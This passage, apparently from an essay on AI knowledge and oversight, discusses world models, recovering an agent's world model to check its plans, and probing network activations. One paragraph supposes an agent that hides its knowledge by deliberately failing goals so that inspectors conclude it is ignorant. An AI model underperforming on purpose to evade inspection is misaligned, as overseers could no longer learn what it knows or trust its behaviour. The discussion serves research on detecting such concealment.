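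Builders need to decide what an agent should try to learn and what it should store. In principle they could reward good performance and let knowledge develop by itself. But rewards are often rare, and an agent with limited computation may need a separate incentive to explore, as Schmidhuber argued. Information gain and learning progress provide one without defining what knowledge is. Builders also have to choose how to represent what the agent learns. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that "world model" still has no agreed meaning and that some people would apply the term to policies. Zhu therefore adopts a broad definition in which the purpose determines which aspects of the world a model should capture. Builders can accept a different working definition of knowledge for each part of a single robot, such as a model that predicts video, a policy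 with no explicit model and a database of rules, as long as the parts work together.

Inspectors have a harder task, because they want to find out what a machine knows whether or not it has used that knowledge. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could recover a world model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. This would be especially valuable where the agent understands its environment better than its supervisors do, but it would be very laborious. Even the test environment, with only 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An environment described by 100 yes-or-no facts has $2^{100}$ states, and somebody would have to choose which facts to use in the description.

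The method can also recover mistaken beliefs. If we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the same procedure returns that model, whether it is true or false. An inspector with access to the real probabilities could compare the model with them to find where the agent is wrong.

But both versions assume that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it receives. Suppose the agent with the button wants to hide what it knows, and presses the button first for every value of $k$. The method would then give an estimate of 0, and the inspector would conclude that the agent expected the button never to turn heads to tails. The agent would fail at some of the goals, but an ignorant agent would too. The kind of machine Flint worries about could therefore escape detection, just as it could by leaving theorems off the list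 that Alexander's definition relies on.

Another approach is to examine the machine's internals. Researchers often train a second, smaller program, called a probe, to read facts about the environment from a network's activations. They then change the activations to see whether the network behaves as if the facts had changed. This method doesn't depend on the agent achieving its goals, so it could detect knowledge in an agent that plans badly. However, Richens and colleagues point out that it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or partly in each. With enough training, a probe might infer facts that the network never inferred. To decide whether the network knows a fact, researchers therefore need a rule for how much computation the probe may do, and choosing that rule requires at least part of a definition of knowledge.
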